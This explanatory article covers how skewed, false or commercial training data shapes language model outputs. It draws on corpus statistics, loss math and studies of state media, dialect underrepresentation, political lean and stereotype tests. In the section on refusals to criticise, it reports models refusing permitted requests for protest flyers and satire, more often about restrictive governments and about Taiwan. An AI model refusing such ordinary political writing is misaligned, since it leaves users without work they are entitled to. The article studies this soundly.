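# How biased or low-quality training data shapes the outputs and recommendations of generative models

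## What generative models learn from their data, and how that data can be bad

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material by imitating patterns in a very large number of examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and writes its answers one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it says about nurses, vaccines or running shoes comes from its corpus (the text developers train it on) and from later stages in which people and automatic graders score its responses, not from answers written by programmers. If the text or the scores are lopsided, false or paid for, the answers can be too. It is harder to tell how much of a given bad answer is due to the data, because developers rarely publish their data and training adds errors of its own.

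### From web crawl to finished answer

Most corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that an automatic crawler collects. The archive is not a random sample of the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace it to a list of starting addresses from a 2008 crowdsourcing effort, and note that large crawls favour wikis, news sites and blogs and lean heavily towards English. The web itself also overrepresents an active minority of users, who write most of it.

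Developers usually keep secret how they process the crawl. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, because its developers released the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion web documents. The developers used simple rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing exact and near copies cut the pool to 9.7 billion. Removing exact duplicates alone cut *CuraWeb* (2026), another English web corpus, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

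The next step is the quality filter, a rule or classifier used to decide which documents to keep. The Olmo team trained a small classifier on examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples came from three collections of chatbot-style instructions and conversations and a set of plain-language explanations, while the ordinary ones came from a sample of web pages. "Quality" here therefore means something like resemblance to a helpful explanation, so a fluent, well-organised falsehood can score well. Some developers now try to assess factual accuracy directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, whose developers used language models to score each document for factual accuracy, coherence, web noise and safety. The choice of good examples also affects whose writing is kept. According to research reviewed by Ziems and colleagues, filters that use Wikipedia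 and similar pages as their standard tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

Developers then have to decide how much of each kind of data to include. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture of topics, and chose the mixture they expected to score best on a suite of tests. This raised science, mathematics and software far above their natural share of the web. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

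Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs on this mix and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by tuning it first on example answers, then on preference data (records of which of two answers is better), and then by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good responses. Developers choose who writes the examples, who rates the answers and what the grader rewards. The pool of raters can be very small or heavily skewed. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University built one widely used safety dataset with 28 annotators, and that in OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors, 89.1% of the annotators identified as male.

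### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to make a single quantity small. That quantity is the average negative log probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the text so far (the context), $x_i$ is the token that followed it in the corpus, and $N$ is the number of predictions. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, and grows large as that probability approaches 0.

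Now take a single context $c$ that occurs $n(c)$ times in the corpus, with token $w$ following it $n(c,w)$ times. Its share of the total cost is $-\sum_w n(c,w)\log p(w \mid c)$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. The cost reaches its minimum when shifting a sliver of probability between tokens no longer helps, which requires the ratio $n(c,w)/p(w \mid c)$ to be the same for every token. Only one set of probabilities satisfies that:

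$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{n(c,w)}{n(c)}$$

This is simply the frequency with which $w$ follows $c$ in the corpus.

Suppose 100 sentences in the corpus begin "The nurse said that", and 90 of them continue with "she" and 10 with "he". A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. At 0.99 the loss is 0.47, and at 0.9 it is 0.33, the lowest possible. Training therefore penalises a model that gives both pronouns equal probability more than one that almost never predicts "he". The loss doesn't depend on the actual share of women among nurses, or on whether a sentence about vaccines is true. It does depend on how often a text appears, so a press release that a hundred websites have copied counts a hundred times unless somebody removes the copies.

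Real models only partly reach this optimum. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their training corpus. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of a sample that deliberately mixed common and rare strings. These matches were mostly fixed formulas and snippets of code. When a string occurred only once or twice, the model usually drew on patterns from other text instead of copying the one continuation that appeared in the corpus. More surprisingly, the fit was also poor for some very frequent contexts with many possible continuations. The examples Izzo lists carry as much uncertainty as a choice among roughly 50 to 400 equally likely tokens, so a choice between two pronouns ought to be much easier to fit. "About 0.9" is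 therefore a fair expectation for the nurse example, though not a guarantee.

Post-training further weakens the link between a model's training data and its outputs. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all base models are well calibrated when they answer without step-by-step reasoning, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but that post-training can undo this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning and found that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average while calibration error rose by 13.1%. A chatbot's choice of pronoun can therefore differ from its base model's. The method used to pick each token from the model's probabilities can also exaggerate an existing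 skew.

### Four kinds of defect

Skewed sourcing means that some groups, places, viewpoints or publishers have far more or far less text in the corpus than they would in a fair sample. A corpus can be skewed even if every document in it is accurate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts the share of state media in Uyghur web data at up to 17.8%, so a model that learns Uyghur from the web may learn a good part of it from text published by governments.

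The most obvious defect in training data is false content, such as errors, rumours, conspiracy theories and outdated advice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that base models may reproduce errors from their training data. Post-training reduces some of these errors, especially common misconceptions.

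Wrong or slanted labels can enter the data wherever a person or program judges an example. A tired rater may click the wrong answer, and a pool of raters may share a preference for long or flattering answers. The examples that define "good" text for a quality filter are also labels, and they affect which of billions of documents the filter keeps.

Some content is distorted for profit, such as fake reviews, advertisements presented as advice, and pages stuffed with keywords to rank higher in search results. Developers filter for it. The Olmo team, for example, discarded any PDF in which spam and search-optimisation keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words. This catches crude keyword stuffing but not a well-written paid review, which contains no telltale keywords and may mislead readers about how most buyers feel even if it is literally true.

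These kinds of bad data overlap. A fake review, for example, is both false and commercial. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. Fact-checking does nothing to correct skewed sourcing, and a biased panel of raters stays biased however many sources are added.

### Why more data cures noise but not bias

Suppose a pair of headphones deserves 3.5 stars. Honest buyers scatter around that figure by about one star in either direction, according to taste and luck. This is random noise, and in an average the high ratings offset the low ones. Suppose also that the seller's paid reviews lift the average by half a star. This is systematic bias. For $n$ ratings with bias $b$ and scatter $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average is

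$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 100 ratings, noise moves the average by about 0.1 stars; with 10,000, by about 0.01. More ratings don't reduce the half-star error, so the average converges on the wrong value, 4.0.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys from the first months of the COVID-19 vaccination campaign with official records. The largest recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By late May 2021, it put the share of vaccinated adults at 70%, when the true figure was 53% (Harvard University, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, 2021). A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed within a few points of the true figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey was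 no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

They explain the collapse with an exact formula:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here, $N$ is the population size, $n$ the number of responses, $\sigma$ the spread of the answers, and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that person at all. With a population of 250 million, 250,000 responses and an evenly split question, a correlation of just 0.005, too small to notice, produces an error of about 8 percentage points. A random sample of the same size would typically be off by about 0.1 points. Adjusting for known gaps did not fix the problem in a Census Bureau survey, which weighted its responses by education and race and still came out more than ten points too high.

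*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the Facebook survey's designers, objects that the framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose. The objection is fair about where the 17 points came from, but it gives no reason to think that another million responses from the same source would have removed them. Similarly, adding more text from the same lopsided sources to a training corpus only makes the model learn the lopsided frequencies more precisely.

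### Three routes to a recommendation

When someone asks a chatbot to recommend a running shoe, data can influence the answer in three ways. One is through parametric memory, which is what the model retains from training alone. If a brand's name appeared alongside praise thousands of times in the training data, the model tends to repeat that association.

Another is fine-tuning on ratings, which means further training on human judgments or behaviour. The ratings may be preference data about whole answers or shopping records. Preference data often passes through a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommenders that turn each product into a short code of tokens and predict the next code from what a user has clicked, viewed or bought. The counting argument above also applies to these recommenders, with purchases in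 place of words.

With retrieval, the system fetches web pages or product listings when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's context. In the notation used earlier, training changes $\theta$, while retrieval changes only the context $c$. A fake review in the search results can sway a model even if its training data was clean, but the influence ends when the search tool stops returning the review. If the model learned from the fake review in pretraining, the influence lasts until the developers retrain or correct the model. If somebody plants a page on the web and a chatbot changes its recommendation the next day, retrieval almost certainly caused the change, so the result is very little evidence about the effect of training data.

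### What counts as evidence of cause

The cleanest test is an ablation, in which researchers train two models that differ in one part of their training data and compare them. Producing the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, 47 of those days for pretraining and the related stages, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Most researchers cannot afford to repeat that for every suspect part of the data, so they run ablations on small models. Alternatively, they can use continued pretraining, in which they train a finished model further on added documents and compare it with a copy that did not get them. This also shows cause, although documents added last may affect the model more than they would have if mixed in from the start.

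Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, varied the training data and the model design separately. They trained 243 small models on Wikipedia text with none, a third or all of a set of 1,000 stereotyped sentences mixed in. They gave each model a stereotype score, the share of test pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart; 50% means no preference. Transformers, the usual design for language models, use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier words. Among models with the standard form of attention, average scores ranged from 40% to 47% without the added sentences and from 46% to 51% with a third of them. Adding the rest did not raise the scores further. Stereotyped text making up under 0.1% of the sentences therefore appears to have shifted the models, though scores varied a good deal between runs. Design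 also affected the score. In simple word-counting models trained on the same Wikipedia text, lengthening the word sequences they count from two words to six lowered it from 51% to 26%.

Nobody outside the company can run such a test on a big commercial model, so researchers rely instead on correlations between the model's outputs and what they suspect is in its training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit in which models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The paper describes this result, from one of its six studies, as correlational. Languages differ in many other ways, including how much text exists in each and how much post-training models get in it, and any of these could produce part of the pattern.

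A false answer does not prove that the corpus contained a false document. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a well-calibrated base model will make errors even if its corpus has none, because it must spread probability over plausible statements it cannot tell apart. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is correct.

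## How unbalanced sources slant what a model says

### What large open corpora contain

Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. The ending of a web address is a rough guide to where a page comes from. In the 2026 crawls that Common Crawl has broken down by ending, European endings such as .de and .fr account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. Another 45% of pages are under .com and .net, which belong to no region, so the African figure leaves out any African newspaper that publishes on a .com address. But Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, and .com addresses seem unlikely to include enough African pages to close the gap.

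The shares also depend on the crawler. Europe's was 22.8% in 2012, 6.0% in 2013 and 28.0% in 2019. Europeans' use of the web did not fall and recover that sharply, so Common Crawl probably changed the lists of addresses it worked from.

In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. That survey counts sites rather than pages or words, so the balance in a corpus can differ. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated and unaudited digest of Common Crawl's language counts, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages and Amharic at 0.0046%, though each has tens of millions of speakers. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers, or some 0.8% of humanity, which is around 60 times its share of pages.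 Skrenta's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists language identification and support for underrepresented languages among the Common Crawl foundation's current work.

A site's share of a corpus has little to do with its importance. CulturaX is an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, mostly drawn from Common Crawl. In its Chinese portion, a hair-styling business's website has the second-most documents. The supplement to *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* lists 110,622 documents from that site, more than from any news site.

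### A dialect that corpora distort

A shortage of one variety of a language is harder to spot, because every page carries the same language label. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many Black Americans speak. In AAL, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and "he running" needs no "is". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for AAL in 12 mostly English open corpora, using an existing classifier built from tweets. It labelled 0.007% of documents in the RedPajama corpus as AAL, 0.07% in C4 (a widely used, cleaned-up extract of Common Crawl) and 0.12% in Dolma. The highest share, 0.18%, was in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the classifier found 15,907 AAL documents among 1.8 billion.

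Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%, where it was wrong most often. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

The C4 texts that did show features of AAL had problems too. The annotators thought 51% of them were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't look human-written, and others came from company accounts using the dialect to sell something ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate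 for a model to generate. The stereotype figure is much less reliable than the native-speaker figure. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three annotators scored 0.62 on whether a native speaker wrote a text but −0.02 on whether it was stereotyped, so the 24.5% mostly reflects their differing opinions.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters over equal numbers of texts in African American Language (AAL) and texts in the English of white Americans. Thirteen gave the AAL texts lower scores, which makes a developer more likely to discard them. Two of the other three had Wikipedia among their examples of good writing. Cruder tools can do more damage. C4's list of banned words removed 37% of the documents labelled AAL, compared with about 8% of all documents.

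Filters may still matter less than sources. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of natural AAL conversation over tweets and song lyrics, so they would have kept the most faithful material, but the web has little of it. Deas and colleagues did not train a model on any of these corpora, so it remains an inference that thin and distorted data leads to worse answers for AAL speakers.

### From state newsrooms to corpora

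Some institutions, by contrast, publish far more than their fair share of text. Governments have long distributed their messages for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and the *New York Times* has sued to keep its articles out of training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026, uses six studies, five of them about China, to trace government text into training data and then into models' answers.

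The researchers started with two collections of what they call "state-coordinated media". One holds 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that an earlier analysis had traced to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

To find this text in CulturaX, they compared documents by their five-word sequences. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of times that sequence $i$ occurs in two documents, the similarity of the documents is

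$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two articles with 500 distinct sequences each would score 0.2 if they shared 100. As a check, two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

The search matched 3.1 million of roughly 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, but stayed near the average among those that mention soccer or the weather.

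In the paper's count, documents containing state text outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the gap, because it counts state text on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site, and other sites copy Wikipedia too. When the researchers searched for both in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is still large.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company and a machinery maker. Most matches share passages with an official article but don't reprint it, and the researchers think the main cause is stock official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese web. Developers who blocked every government and news site they know of would therefore leave most of the matched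 documents in place.

Commercial training sets are secret, so the second study looked for traces of the same text in the models. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media, many of them strings of slogans about "Xi Jinping Thought". They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest. Five GPT and Claude models closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Those rates were at least as high as the rates for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, such as copyright disclaimers, even though the official phrases were harder to predict by the researchers' measure.

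A model could learn a slogan from the thousands of sites that repeat it, even if its training data included no official newspapers. So the researchers also tested three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models could reproduce some of those as well.

### What the text does to a model

The third study changed the training data, and so carries the most weight on cause. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers gave it continued pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents from one of three sets:

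- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
- ordinary web documents from CulturaX, matched by length, with state-coordinated text left out.

Each version then received the same fine-tuning on English instructions so it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had only the fine-tuning, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

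After further training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese; 50% would mean no change. Training on other state-controlled news or on web documents also moved answers in the government's favour, but less. At the end of training, the researchers asked each model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web documents answered yes. The version trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. Answers shifted most in Chinese, followed by languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese, but they also shifted in English.

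The 80% figure measures how often the answer was more favourable, not by how much. The model was also trained on these articles last, which may have strengthened their effect. The researchers acknowledge this and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. Their supplement includes a repeat of the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state text affects commercial models, the effect should be strongest when people ask in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers into one language, removed the labels and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favorable to the subject of the question. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects,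 they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers used a language model as judge, which let them test more models. The Chinese answer was the more favourable one 88% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, while answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same gap.

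The sixth study went beyond China, covering 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English. They compared the gap between the two answers with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the local-language answer favoured the government than the English one did. For countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed almost no gap, and in some other results the English answer was slightly more favourable.

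Most of these audits date from 2023 to early 2025, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The researchers therefore repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-country comparison on models current in 2026, and put the results on the paper's companion site. The newer models complete official phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. All of them are still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the pro-government gap is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

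### Could something else explain the gap?

Only the Llama experiment shows that state text changes answers. In the audits, the researchers changed only the language of the question, and the answer changed. This shows that the language affects the answer, but not what about the language causes the effect.

The answers to questions about other subjects rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that models are just more positive in Chinese. In a similar check in the cross-country study, the researchers asked about the United States and China in all the local languages and found no link with press freedom.

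Culture is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, even without scripted news. The Llama experiment supports this in part, because ordinary Chinese web documents also made the model more favourable. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics, so the scripting has its own effect. But culture and state control are hard to separate, because censors remove criticism from the web and what remains looks like public opinion. A method that searches for copied text cannot count the documents that censors deleted.

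The cross-country result has a related weakness. Much of the English text about authoritarian governments is probably harsh criticism by foreign reporters and exiles, while English text about Denmark has no such slant. The gap between English and local-language answers could therefore be wider for autocracies because the English answers are tougher on them, even if the local-language answers were neutral. The researchers tried Spanish and Chinese in place of English and got consistent results, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison. This helps, although outsiders also write most of the Spanish text about Turkmenistan.

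Post-training can't explain the result of the Llama experiment, because it was identical for every version, but it could explain much of the slant in a commercial model. For instance, a developer might have trained the model to raise human rights concerns in English and done less of this in other languages. That would fit the more favorable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but so would the influence of state media, since Beijing's media tend to be friendly to both governments. The check with questions about China is evidence against the post-training explanation. If models were simply less careful in languages such as Turkmen or Vietnamese, the same link with press freedom should appear when they discuss China.

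Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them. They seem right that an effect exists, but its size in commercial models is still unknown. To measure it, a developer would have to train a model twice, once without the matched documents. The researchers think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. They expect it to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and is spoken mostly in one country. These conditions are not specific to propaganda, and the researchers found signs of the same mechanism in a small side study of national vaccine schedules.

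DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may be a different case. Its R1 model gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. A newer version, V4 Pro, ranks as the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages. If Chinese-language web text were the only cause, the English answers should be noticeably less pro-China. Post-training under Chinese regulation is a more plausible explanation.

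### Refusals to criticise

Two months after the *Nature* paper, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reported what looked like the same problem. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested 10 models from six companies in March 2026, entirely in English and from an Australian internet address. It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive one.

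ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, discussed this alongside the Waight study. The two are less alike than they look, because Waight and colleagues measured how favorable an answer was, while the Board measured whether the model did the task at all. When the Board asked for opinions, models refused 41% of the time for restrictive and permissive governments alike. Those that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave a straight answer about supporting an authority in a restrictive country, it advised against it, nearly always citing human rights. A model that had absorbed those governments' publicity would be unlikely to do that. Models were less willing to endorse protests against restrictive governments, but they often gave the danger to protesters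 as the reason.

This evidence points to post-training, where models mostly learn to decline requests. The companies' corpora probably overlap a great deal, since most draw on the same public web, yet their models' refusals differ. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of those about the permissive places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, while a Claude Sonnet model refused 16% and 59%. The Claude model also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, so the law can't explain those refusals, but training the model to be wary of sensitive subjects could.

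Pretraining may still be part of the cause. Some models cited Thailand's law against insulting the king as a reason to refuse, which requires information about the law that they may have picked up in pretraining. However, models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and the Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. The possibilities it lists include biased data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions.

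### Left and right in open corpora

Political slant also comes from sources other than governments. Many earlier studies found that chatbots lean left on policy questions, and researchers can check whether the training data of open models leans the same way. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each of six datasets and had a language model label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered all documents without a clear lean, most of which were not political.

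| Dataset | Where developers used it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| Dolma | Pretraining, OLMo 2 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pretraining, OLMo 2 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| SFT-Mix | Example answers, OLMo 2 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
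| DPO-Mix | Preference data, OLMo 2 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Left- and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of sites. Blogs supplied much of the political text on both sides, but a larger share of the right-leaning text. The *Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the biggest sources on the left. In Dolmino, which was filtered more strictly for quality than Dolma, established news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones. Right-leaning text there came almost entirely from blogs, with sites such as Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research prominent among the rest. The left-leaning text in this mix is therefore more professional than the right-leaning text, which is often eccentric, and counting documents doesn't capture that difference.

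The ratios may partly reflect classifier errors. When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that experts had labelled, it classified 14.1% of the neutral ones as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. That is a ratio of 2.6 to one, almost exactly what they report for The Pile. Since well over 90% of each corpus is neutral, even a low error rate could account for much of the imbalance. A second check, without the classifier, was to count documents from news outlets of known leaning and correct for the larger number of left-leaning outlets on the list. Left-leaning outlets still supplied 59% to 65% of the documents. The lean is therefore probably real, but among news sources it is closer to 1.5 or 1.9 to one.

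To compare corpora with models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across different wordings and prompts. If it agreed $A$ times and disagreed $D$ times, its stance was

$$S = \frac{A-D}{A+D}$$

which runs from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). Ceron and colleagues combined these into scores for eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, giving more weight to consistent answers. They scored the training documents in a similar way, from the numbers that supported and opposed each policy. Corpus and model scores had an average correlation of 0.87.

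Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the evidence isn't decisive. The pretraining corpora are also so similar, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between Dolma and the others, that a model would match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. On foreign policy, the pretraining documents and the models leaned in opposite directions, perhaps because the statements were mostly about the European Union and the documents about American wars and trade. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish cause.

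In their comparison of training stages, OLMo 2 already leaned the same way before post-training, though its answers were weak and inconsistent. Post-training made the answers firmer without changing their direction, even though under 2.5% of the post-training documents were political. This suggests that the direction comes from pretraining. However, those political documents leaned even further left, and nobody has trained the model without them to measure their effect.

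*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined C4 alone, using language models prompted with different personas to label text on 15 contested topics. It reports a clear progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, and a fairly even balance on economic topics. The economic result differs from that of Ceron and colleagues, who found that pretraining documents mostly opposed liberal, free-market economic policy. The corpora share some sources, so the difference may come from how each team defined the topics and labelled the text. The C4 researchers also fine-tuned models and report evidence that political bias in web text can carry over into answers. Like the Llama experiment on Chinese news, this fine-tuning shows that chosen text can shift a model's answers, but not how far the same text shifted them when it was a few percent of its training data.

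## How word patterns in the data become stereotyped text

Next-token prediction trains a model to match the word patterns in its corpus, so the model can learn a stereotype that nobody meant to teach it. Researchers look for stereotyped associations by counting words in the corpus and by testing which sentences the trained model assigns a higher probability.

### Counting associations in a corpus

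Raw counts are a poor measure of association because some words are common everywhere. "He" may turn up near "nurse" fairly often just because "he" turns up often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the share of sentences that contain the word $u$, $P(v)$ the share that contain $v$, and $P(u,v)$ the share that contain both. A PMI of 0 means that the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, +1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often.

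Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, of which 100,000 contain "she" and 200,000 contain "he". Each job below appears in 1,000 sentences, so if jobs and pronouns were unrelated, we would expect 100 of those sentences to contain "she" and 200 to contain "he".

| Job | Sentences with "she" | PMI with "she" | Sentences with "he" | PMI with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 400 | +2 | 100 | −1 |
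| teacher | 200 | +1 | 200 | 0 |
| engineer | 50 | −1 | 400 | +1 |

"Teacher" appears with "she" as often as with "he" in the corpus, but pointwise mutual information (PMI) links it more strongly to "she" because "she" is the rarer word. A model that learned this corpus well would match the raw frequencies and use the two pronouns about equally for teachers. PMI therefore shows which associations a corpus contains, but doesn't directly predict what a model will write. It also ignores meaning, so "Italians are not lazy" strengthens the link between "Italians" and "lazy" as much as "Italians are lazy" does.

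### Testing a model for the same associations

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. CrowS-Pairs consists of matched sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same claim about young people. StereoSet includes sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) gives the example of "The Hispanic is usually", which can end in "dirty", "clean" or "paper". The nonsense ending checks that the model has a basic grasp of language, since a model that chose at random would otherwise look perfectly fair.

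Both tests yield the stereotype score described earlier. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compute it as

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\log P(s_i)}{|s_i|}>\frac{\log P(a_i)}{|a_i|}\right]$$

where $s_i$ is the stereotyped sentence, $a_i$ its counterpart and $|\cdot|$ the length in bytes. The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing by length keeps a longer sentence from losing just because it has more words to predict.

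The score records only which sentence in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. A model that makes the stereotype 1% more probable in every pair scores 100%, the same as one that makes it a thousand times more probable. A model with strong biases in opposite directions on different topics can score 50%.

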